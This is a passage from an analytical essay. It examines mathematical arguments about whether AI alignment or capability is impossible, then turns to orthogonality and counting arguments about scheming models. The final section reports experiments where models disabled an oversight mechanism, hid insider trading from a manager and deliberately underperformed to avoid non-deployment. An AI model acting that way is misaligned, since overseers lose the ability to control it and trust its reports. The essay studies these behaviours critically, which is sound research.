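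The first participant then suggested that the obstacle might be self-reference, because perhaps no program can understand and alter its own workings while guaranteeing that it keeps to fixed constraints. The other offered a program that endlessly changes its own source code and changes it back, while provably staying within very tight limits. The first replied that one easy case refutes nothing, just as a program that recognises some halting programs does not refute Turing's proof that no program can decide every case. This reply defends the claim that there is no general method for safe self-modification. But only the stronger claim that safe self-modification is impossible would make alignment impossible, and a single example is enough to refute it.

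The second participant doubted that even the stronger theorem would have much effect, since a developer who cannot be certain that a system is safe might still be 99.9% confident and launch it. In most disaster scenarios, someone launches a system without a proof. On this view, anyone who could persuade the world to require a proof before launch would already have won most of the policy argument, whether or not such a proof can exist.

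## Complexity proofs that AI cannot become capable

People also use theorems about computation to argue that AI will never become capable enough to be dangerous, or even very useful. The best-known early case is *Perceptrons* (1969), a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about machines that classify patterns by checking whether the sum of their weighted inputs exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute certain functions, whatever the weights. The smallest example has two inputs, and the output should be 1 only when exactly one is on. Each weight must therefore exceed the threshold by itself. The threshold can't be below zero, because the output must be 0 when both inputs are off. The sum of the weights therefore also exceeds the threshold, and the machine wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

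Minsky and Papert had no such theorem about networks with more layers. They offered what they called an "intuitive judgment" that the extension would be "sterile". That judgment was wrong, though the theorems still hold. An extra layer is enough for the two-input problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and the output unit can subtract the second result from the first. By the late 1980s researchers had a practical way to train such networks, and today's language models have dozens of layers. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that people read the book both as a proof about single-layer machines and as a broader, unproven claim that layered ones could not represent complex functions at any practical size.

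Guerzhoy also describes a more recent prediction of this kind. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller showed that the language model GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text could do so. GPT-3, which appeared the same year, could do simple addition.

### What the Ingenia theorem proves

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a proof that covers every method of learning, including any not yet invented. They wanted to rebut claims that human-level AI is inevitable and close, which they think are damaging the scientific study of the mind. They accept that human thought is a kind of computation, and hence that some algorithm behaves as people do. But they deny that anyone can find that algorithm, or even a rough approximation, by training on data.

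Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour that a person might display in it, and the examples contain no errors. For every situation there is a set B_s of human-like behaviours within the set B of all possible behaviours. The engineer must find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that satisfies

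Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n², the program has to beat guessing by only one in a million. The engineer also needs only a similarly small probability of finding such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. In their Ingenia theorem, they state that it is intractable, meaning that no efficient method solves it.

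The proof is a reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in this problem pairs an n-bit string with a single bit, and it is guaranteed that either some efficient program of size at most k predicts the bit perfectly or no program of that size predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. Anyone who had an efficient learner for AI-by-Learning could run it on these examples many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one. If a perfect program exists, the best one will very probably beat chance in the tests, and if no program of that size beats chance, it very probably won't. The learner would therefore give an efficient solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. But a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no such solution exists, given the usual assumption that NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently even by computers that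 can make random choices.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and say they will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" however impressive they look. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece won't help, because an efficient way to make the pieces and put them together would be an efficient way to make the whole.

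### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

The reduction works for AI-by-Learning as van Rooij and colleagues formally define it. But Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that the distribution D describes human behaviour when they introduce the problem, but can be any distribution when they prove the theorem. The reduction gives the learner examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which are unrelated to human behaviour. A learner could do well on human behaviour and fail on those examples, and then the reduction would not work. The appendix to the proof avoids this by requiring a learner that works "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the theorem is correct, but it shows only that no efficient learner can learn everything, which researchers have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

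This misreading of "no general procedure" also causes trouble with the halting problem. A theorem that every learner fails on some distribution doesn't identify a distribution on which every learner fails, let alone show that human behaviour is one. The theorem could not apply to a single distribution that a fixed program can imitate, and Van Rooij and colleagues grant that such a program exists for human behaviour. A learner that ignored its data and printed that program would solve the problem at once. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but the theorem doesn't measure how hard it is to find.

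Guerzhoy also applies the kind of substitution test that CSER used on the halting argument. The proof does not depend on any fact about people, so one can replace human-like intelligence with image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The argument would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network that put the right label among its top five guesses about 85% of the time. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible labels would do so 0.5% of the time.

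The success of existing systems seems to conflict with the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that AI looks human-like only in undemanding tests, and that stricter ones expose the difference. There is evidence that image networks make mistakes people would not make, so this is a reasonable point about whether the networks are good models of human vision. But it doesn't resolve the conflict, because the theorem's formal standard requires only slightly better performance than chance, and they say explicitly that existing systems fail to meet it. Almost no random string of 100 characters is a sensible English sentence, so a chatbot that gave one sensible reply of that length in a hundred attempts would already be far above the required level. Intractability concerns how fast the required resources grow as situations become more complex, so success at any particular size doesn't refute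 the theorem. For the same reason, the theorem gives no forecast for the next few decades.

They also defend the proof by arguing that its assumptions make the engineer's job easier than it really is. Real data are noisy and biased, and real engineers want much more than a tiny improvement on guessing, so if the easy version is intractable, the real one must be too. This argument would work if every simplification made the task easier, but letting D be arbitrary makes it much harder. The size limit also makes it harder. In the reduction, the learner's program can't be longer than the limit on the hidden program it is trying to match, so the proof as given doesn't cover a learner that returns a somewhat longer program. Developers of neural networks seldom look for the shortest program that does a job.

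The most promising way to repair the proof starts from van Rooij and colleagues' claim that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Human behaviour would then include the results of arbitrary algorithms, some of which are presumably impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this would prove anything interesting. A person's working memory is small, so most long calculations leave written steps, and a learner that sees the steps has an easier task. If the data leave the steps out, the result may be true but trivial. For instance, a learner can't predict messages that someone has encrypted with a secret random key, but neither can other people. And if the algorithms people use are already available as computer code, a learner could pick them up from the code. Guerzhoy concludes that a repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like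 behaviour, which doesn't exist, and would have to show that the unlearnable part of that behaviour matters.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the Ingenia theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. Guerzhoy did not prove the opposite claim, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is therefore a fair answer to anyone who says that a general theory of learning guarantees success.

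In the 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy adds a more speculative argument. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language, so if producing such organisms is computationally intractable, either NP-hard problems have efficient solutions or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a good reply to the loose claim that no practical process could produce a human-level mind. It is weaker against the theorem itself, because evolution did not work by copying samples of human behaviour, and a single success at one problem size doesn't contradict a claim about how difficulty grows with size.

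### No free lunch

Sceptics about machine learning sometimes appeal to older results, the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved for learning from labelled examples in 1996. The theorems concern performance averaged over every possible function. For example, if a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings of three bits, and a learner sees the correct answers for seven of them, exactly two functions fit those answers. They disagree about the eighth string, so any guess is right half the time when averaged over the two. The same reasoning works for problems of other sizes, so averaged over all functions, a sophisticated learner does no better on unseen cases than one that guesses blindly.

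Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, warns that the theorem that no algorithm is best for every problem is often misread as showing that no better algorithm exists for the problem at hand. Drawing a conclusion about AI from the theorem would require the further premise that the world is as patternless as a function chosen at random. That premise would also imply that children and animals can't learn.

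Real data are highly structured, and learners have inductive biases, or tendencies to prefer some patterns to others. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images and makes them unusually easy to train on photographs. Researchers may never find suitable biases for human-level AI, but no theorem shows that they won't. The Ingenia theorem is harder to dismiss than no-free-lunch results in one respect. Most of the functions in Wolpert's average have no short description, whereas van Rooij and colleagues assume that a compact, efficient program lies behind the data and show that finding it can still be intractable, though their result concerns only the worst case.

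### The cost of one token

A later argument is about running a trained model rather than training one. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that language models, and agents built from them, cannot carry out or check tasks above a fairly low level of complexity. Few people noticed the paper until January 2026, when *Wired* covered it and other outlets followed. Landymore, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, quoted what Vishal Sikka told *Wired* about agents: "There is no way they can be reliable."

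A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that compare every token in the text with every other. If a model represents each token as a list of d numbers, processing N tokens this way takes about N² × d operations, whatever the text asks for. Sikka and Sikka ran a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on prompts of 17 tokens and counted 109,243,372,873 operations each time. (Most of these come from multiplying by the model's three billion weights. With so short a prompt, N²d is less than a million, so the formula is a poor guide to the actual total, although the total is indeed fixed.)

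Sikka and Sikka combine this with the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It shows that with sufficiently more time, computers can solve problems they could not solve with less. For example, a computer can solve some yes-or-no problems in about n³ steps but not in about n². Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt of length N contains a task of size n < N with complexity n³ or higher, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident, without properly carrying out the task.

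But N²d is the amount of computation needed to produce one token. A model that writes T tokens repeats this computation T times and can use its earlier output as notes. Sikka and Sikka mention this, but they hold that choosing likely tokens one after another is different from carrying out the task. Their proof does not justify this distinction, and the same reasoning fails for an ordinary computer. A processor completes each instruction in a tiny, fixed time, yet it can sort a million names by carrying out many instructions.

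Theorists have worked out quite precisely what the extra tokens add. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), proved bounds for models that write intermediate tokens before answering. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) states them as

TIME(r(n)) ⊆ CoT(r(n)) ⊆ TIME*(r(n)² + n²).

Here TIME(r(n)) is the class of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in about r(n) steps, and CoT(r(n)) is the class that some transformer can solve by writing about r(n) intermediate tokens. The asterisk means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. A transformer can therefore solve a problem that takes a Turing machine n³ steps by writing about n³ tokens, and if no Turing machine can solve the problem faster, the transformer needs at least about n to the power 1.5. For n = 100, that is between a thousand and a million tokens,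 ignoring constant factors. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that complexity theorists call efficiently solvable.

A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of intermediate tokens it can write. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), proofs of such results typically use these tokens to record the machine's state and the contents of its tape, and have the transformer carry out the machine's steps as it writes.

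These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and they assume that the precision of the model's arithmetic can grow slowly with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large transformer so many times is probably infeasible. But the constructions are still counterexamples to Sikka and Sikka's claim that every language model must fail on tasks above their threshold.

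A transformer that produces no intermediate tokens is more limited than counting its operations suggests. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that nearly all known results place such models inside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Theorists expect many efficiently solvable problems to lie outside this class, especially those whose steps must follow one another. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues showing that intermediate tokens let a model with a fixed number of layers solve such serial problems, which would otherwise need more and more layers. A user who demands an immediate one-word answer to a long calculation therefore risks getting a wrong answer.

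Sikka and Sikka anticipated the question about reasoning models, which write many tokens before they answer. They don't believe the extra tokens overcome the complexity limit, though they call this an intuition and promise a more rigorous analysis. One of their reasons is that the basic operation still has the same limited complexity, which even a single step of a task may exceed. The theorems on intermediate tokens answer this, because a computation can always be divided into steps small enough for one pass. Their other reason is that developers allow far too few tokens for many complex tasks. This argument is better, but developers can allow more, so it doesn't show that the tasks are impossible. They cite a study by researchers at Apple in which reasoning models failed on harder versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks. With 20 disks the shortest solution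 has 1,048,575 moves, which is too many for most models or any person to write out, though a program of a few lines can print them.

Long calculations are also difficult for models in practice. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that models were less likely to succeed on tasks that took a conventional program longer to run. Models also succeeded less often when they reasoned for longer, and the study concludes that extra reasoning time is unlikely to overcome their limitations. That inference is doubtful, because harder problems could lead to both longer reasoning and more failures even if the extra reasoning helped. The study also found that conventional programs were vastly more efficient than models at the same tasks, which is a good reason to let a model write and run programs. Theoretical running time does not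 predict a model's effort very well either. *LLM Complexity* (2026) gives two counterexamples to the idea that models use more tokens on problems with a higher worst-case running time.

### Running times, exact answers and checking

Even for a single step, Sikka and Sikka's examples don't fit their theorem. One is the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of n points in about n³ steps. That is only one algorithm's running time, and the time-hierarchy theorem applies only to problems that no algorithm can solve faster. Nobody had proved that finding shortest paths requires n³ steps, and in October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. Sikka and Sikka also use the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ steps,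 but Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969.

The argument also leaves out the length of the input. A full table of distances between 100 cities has about 10,000 entries, so the prompt has at least several thousand tokens. By the paper's own formula, the model then performs at least tens of millions of operations before it writes anything, while Floyd-Warshall needs about one million. Counting operations therefore can't rule out that a model could find the shortest paths in a single pass. It doesn't show that a model could do so either, because the operations would also have to be in the right order.

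In their other main example, agents must verify that a route through n cities is the shortest possible. Sikka and Sikka stipulate that the verifier may not use heuristics, approximations or bounds computed in advance, and conclude that it has to compare the route with every alternative, which for 20 cities means about 10¹⁷ routes. But an exact method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 avoids this by building the best route from the best routes through smaller sets of cities. It takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, or about 420 million for 20 cities, which a laptop can do in seconds. The number of steps still grows exponentially, so the example does illustrate a real difficulty for large n. However, a delivery company mostly wants a good route and has little use for a proof that it is the shortest.

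One argument, which uses matrix multiplication as an example, is that one agent can't in general check another's work, because checking a task of complexity n³ would itself take at least n³ steps. But matrix multiplication is a counterexample. Rusins Freivalds described a faster test in the 1970s. To check a claimed product C of matrices A and B, one chooses a random list x of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times x. This takes about 3n² multiplications and catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Twenty repetitions, each with a new random x, miss a wrong answer less than once in a million. Mathematical proofs can also be easier to check than to find. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof that an AI model had helped to find.

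Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together can "obviously achieve higher abilities", and they mention combining models with more rigorous tools. This concession removes most of their theorem's practical force. Landymore reports a similar comment by Vishal Sikka, who told *Wired* that the limitation belongs to a "pure LLM" and that people can build components around the model to overcome it. However, the theorem explicitly covers agents, and most agents in use are models with components around them. The headline about agents being incapable of functional work therefore followed from the theorem as written, but contradicted what Vishal Sikka was saying.

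Some theorems about errors hold for every model, with or without extra components. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves that any computable model that answers yes or no to every instance of the halting problem gives infinitely many wrong answers. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a list and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The result applies to every other computer program too, and it assumes that the model must always answer. Landymore mentions work by OpenAI researchers who accept that accuracy will never reach 100% but deny that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Even infinitely many errors can be very rare, or occur only on questions nobody asks.

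### Results by December 2026

Sikka and Sikka considered writing and verifying software especially relevant because it was already one of the main uses of language models. Jarred Sumner (July 2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The project had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising the AI model Claude. Engineer's Codex (November 2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reported that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer drove most of the work, with support from a team. Both projects plainly produced working software, though neither shows that agents are reliable without supervision. Both are also consistent with the time-hierarchy theorem, because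 an agent on such a project produces a very large number of tokens and can run compilers and tests as it works.

The Ingenia theorem is harder to compare with results, because its formal problem is about resembling people while its conclusion is also about matching their abilities. Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that performance could not scale up to situations of human-level complexity. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*, leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A defender of the theorem could say that the model solves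 the environments in a way no person would. That may well be true, and it would matter to a psychologist who wanted to use the model as a theory of human thought. But a machine can do human work without making human mistakes, so the objection would do little to reassure someone worried about what such a system can do.

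## From possible goals to likely goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that nobody should assume a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically have good aims, though some people expect this. Others have since concluded from the same considerations that a superintelligent machine would almost certainly have bad aims. This much stronger conclusion needs further premises about how training shapes a machine's goals.

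### The orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could "in principle" have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A superintelligent machine could therefore have counting grains of sand or making paperclips as its final goal.

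The qualification "more or less" allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system with too little memory to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent for long. "In principle" makes the thesis a claim about logical possibility. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it may not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or a "human-respecting" one.

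Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complicated for any agent to work with. For the remaining goals, the paper describes ways to construct a highly intelligent agent that has them. One uses AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designer attaches to it. AIXI plans the same way for every reward, so it can be given any measurable goal. But no computer can run AIXI, and the computable approximations need absurd amounts of computing power.

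Armstrong extends the argument to machines that could physically exist by imagining an AIXI-like agent that designs the best feasible machine for its own goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that even this designer would fail for some goals. This makes the thesis harder to deny but doesn't prove it, since whether the designer would succeed is what the two sides disagree about.

Armstrong's argument from oracles is better. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose developers connect one to an AI of human ability with goal G. The AI asks the oracle where each available action would lead and takes the one that best serves G. The combined system plans with superhuman skill and pursues G, and developers could replace G without changing the oracle. Anyone who rejects this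 argument must hold that nobody could build an oracle, or that its answers would somehow be useless for certain goals. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it.

An early draft of *General purpose intelligence* informally describes the view it opposes as the idea that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality". Some philosophers and computer scientists have defended versions of this view. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who starts from Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents. Proving that a brilliant but immoral agent is possible would be enough to refute such a view. Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning to people who build AI that it won't have good goals just because it is intelligent, and that they must work to instil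 them.

The thesis applies equally to good and bad goals. If a superintelligence can have nearly any goal, it can have the goal of doing what its users intend, so a well-aligned superintelligence is possible. In the oracle construction, G could be the goals of a kind and conscientious person. Human brains hold such goals, so they can't be too complicated for an agent to work with. However, a reward signal requires some way to measure success, and counting paperclips is easier than measuring human welfare. Bostrom therefore expected simple goals to be easier to build in than human-like values, but this is a claim about engineering, separate from the thesis. The thesis also fills a gap in the construction by Melo and colleagues, whose provably aligned machine might be useless. It implies that an aligned machine can have any level of ability, though it doesn't provide a way to prove that a particular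 machine is aligned.

A serious objection comes from moral realism. If there are objective moral facts, and nobody can fully understand them without being moved to act on them, then a machine that understood everything would be good. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning while lacking whatever a full understanding of moral facts requires. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still plan around it with perfect efficiency.

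The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think this narrow notion of intelligence creates a problem for the wider argument about risk, which combines the claim that superintelligent AI could escape human control with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They hold that the first claim needs general intelligence while the second needs only the instrumental kind, so the two don't combine. Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, maintains that the risk argument survives. Prediction and planning do seem to be the abilities a machine would need to outmanoeuvre people. A machine that could also reflect on its goals would need some standard to judge them by, and the obvious candidate is the goals it already has. So the objection limits what "intelligence" can mean in the thesis, but the possibility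 claim looks secure.

### From "can" to "probably will"

The name "orthogonality" has made it easier to confuse possible goals with likely ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which suggests that alignment is extremely unlikely. Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not how often they occur.

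In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges traces the shift from claiming that strange goals are possible to claiming that they are likely. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that, among all minds describable in a trillion bits, the claim that at least one has a given property gets "two to the trillionth power chances to be true". This makes sense as an argument that strange minds are possible. Gyges contrasts it with a later statement that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. The size of the space would support this only if training picked minds roughly at random. Gyges compares the inference to the creationist argument that proteins cannot have evolved because almost all random chains of amino acids are useless. Natural selection acts on random mutations but is not itself random, and working proteins tend to resemble other working proteins.

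Gyges is right to criticize inferences from the number of possible minds, but goes too far in treating the whole case for pessimism as one of them. A more careful case for pessimism starts with the models that training doesn't rule out.

### Counting the goals that training permits

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out that version of the argument in order to assess it. A schemer is a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that values gold coins will do well, and so will one that values the reward. But a model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all future time may do equally well, if it understands that it is in training and expects that performing badly would change its goal and so lead to fewer paperclips. The same is true of a model that wants staples, or happiness,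 over all time. Far more goals lead to good performance as a strategy than lead to it directly. So, on this argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

This argument takes into account that training eliminates models that perform badly, so it avoids the mistake of concluding that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. It assumes that the model has goals and understands its situation, and that scheming would work. Carlsmith has doubts about the last assumption, partly because training might keep changing the model's goals even while the model schemes.

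Carlsmith calls this the "strict" counting argument and does not rely on it, because it assumes training is equally likely to produce each model that performs well. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a visitor who prefers Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican restaurant. Similarly, training may be more likely to produce one class of models even if that class has few members.

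A large imbalance in numbers might not matter much either. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts a network's weights in small steps that improve its performance. If each step could halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps would cancel the imbalance, and Carlsmith suggests that a very large training run may have more than a million. However, the steps help only if they favour models that don't scheme, and selection for reward couldn't do that if schemers and other models earned exactly the same reward. Carlsmith hopes that schemers earn slightly less, since they must put effort into working out how to behave and watching for opportunities.

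Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. The idea is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously unless there is a good account of why training would avoid them all. Carlsmith admits that this is "unprincipled and informal". Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model of somewhat more than human ability, trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks. This figure is a judgement based on many considerations, not a result of the count.

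### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, tested the counting argument by replacing schemers with networks that overfit, which memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that generalises must give specific answers to new questions, while one that overfits can give any answers. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

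In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the training examples can assign any of those sums to each of the other problems, so about 10 to the power of 430,096,561 functions fit perfectly. If training chose among them at random, the network would get an unseen problem right about once in 20,000 attempts, but in practice such networks learn to add.

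Ordinary training doesn't produce the bad functions, even though networks can represent them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples but no better than chance on others. The weights of these bad networks are often close to those of good ones.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should assign equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. They argue that it works for dice only because manufacturers design dice to land on each side equally often. They think the hazy version of Carlsmith's argument fails for the same reason, since one can say just as hazily that there are lots of ways to overfit. They estimate the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

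Defenders of counting answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued that one should count the settings of a network's weights, or the programs they implement, instead of functions. Many programs compute a simple function, because specifying it takes only part of a program and the rest is free to vary. A memorised table takes up far more of the program, so fewer programs compute it. Generalisation is then the expected result, and the parody fails. Steven Byrnes added that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. A program that sets its goal by reading whatever random bits come next in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Its goal would be arbitrary, and if it were clever enough it would behave well in training for strategic reasons.

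Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming. Researchers test a network on examples they have held back and, if it fails, change their methods until it succeeds. A successful schemer would pass the equivalent test. Researchers have spent decades discarding methods that overfit, so the good record of today's methods is weaker evidence about a fault that doesn't show up in test results.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, raised in the same discussion, gives each side some support. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right and ignored it. The agent had generalised well but learned the wrong goal, so avoiding overfitting doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. But placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes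 fixed the problem, even though countless odd goals would have fitted those episodes too. Byrnes objects that such an agent is far too simple to scheme, and that a schemer's good answers would fit any set of episodes.

The parody refutes the strict argument, which relied only on the number of models. It doesn't establish a probability of 0.1%, because refuting an argument for a claim is not in itself evidence against the claim. Establishing a probability that low requires evidence about what training favours, and Belrose and Pope offer some. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues suggest that it could escape. This is the right kind of evidence, but it isn't decisive, because a single word in a prompt can already change what a language model does.

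### One toy model, several answers

A small example shows how much depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the candidate models differ only in 20 bits, which determine a model's goal and how it pursues that goal. Pursuing the intended goal requires 12 of the bits to have particular values. The other eight have no effect, so 2⁸ = 256 settings produce such a model. Scheming requires 15 bits to have particular values, because the model must also be disposed to play along and wait. The remaining five bits specify what the schemer wants, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible schemers, each with a different goal.

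Assume that training keeps exactly these models, and apply the principle of indifference in three ways:

| What gets equal probability | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Each goal (32 scheming, 1 intended) | 32/33, about 97% |
| Each type of model (schemer or not) | 1/2, or 50% |
| Each setting of the bits (32 scheming, 256 not) | 32/288, about 11% |

Nothing about the models changes from row to row. Counting settings may seem the most natural choice, since settings are what training adjusts, but the result is then very sensitive to how many bits scheming requires. If it required nine instead of 15, there would be 2¹¹ = 2,048 scheming settings, and the last figure would rise from 11% to 89%. Byrnes's argument amounts to saying that the number is low, because a powerful AI will be able to plan and deceive in any case and a schemer needs little extra. Carlsmith's point about the cost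 of extra reasoning pushes the other way. Nobody has measured the number for a real network, and gradient descent doesn't choose settings with equal probability either. (Theorems about power-seeking count reward functions instead, and face the same question.)

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar point with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. So "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

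A critic of that post replied that how we divide up the possibilities hardly matters for AI, because almost any reasonable way gives friendly goals a tiny share unless someone deliberately writes in a lot of specific information. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, the author replied, a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, yet evolution regularly produces clever animals with legs. The critic is probably right that friendliness needs specific information, but training supplies an enormous amount of it, much of it about people. The dispute is over whether that information is enough and of the right kind. The author conceded that counts are some evidence, though weaker the further they are from how developers train real systems.

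### Deceptive behaviour in the laboratory

Experiments on real models can provide what the counts lack. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute review many of these experiments. They distinguish a model's capability to scheme, which it might show when instructed, from its propensity to scheme without instructions. They accept that in-principle arguments are a good reason to look for both.

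In one experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal, such as more efficient public transport, "at all costs". The models then learned that they could disable an oversight mechanism and that their developers wanted something else. Some disabled the mechanism. In another experiment, a model managing a fictional share portfolio sometimes traded on an insider tip and planned how to hide this from its manager. In a third, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of a set of questions right, and it did worse than it had without that warning.

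Each result proves that models can behave this way. It needs a weaker bridging premise than a thought experiment does, because it comes from a real model. But the researchers were looking for situations that would bring out the behaviour, and would probably have found some even if it were very rare in ordinary use.

Summerfield and colleagues doubt that all the demonstrations prove even this much, and compare them to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. She might have been coining a compound word, or just naming the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. The earlier researchers had relied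 on striking anecdotes, without control conditions or a clear account of what else could explain the signing.

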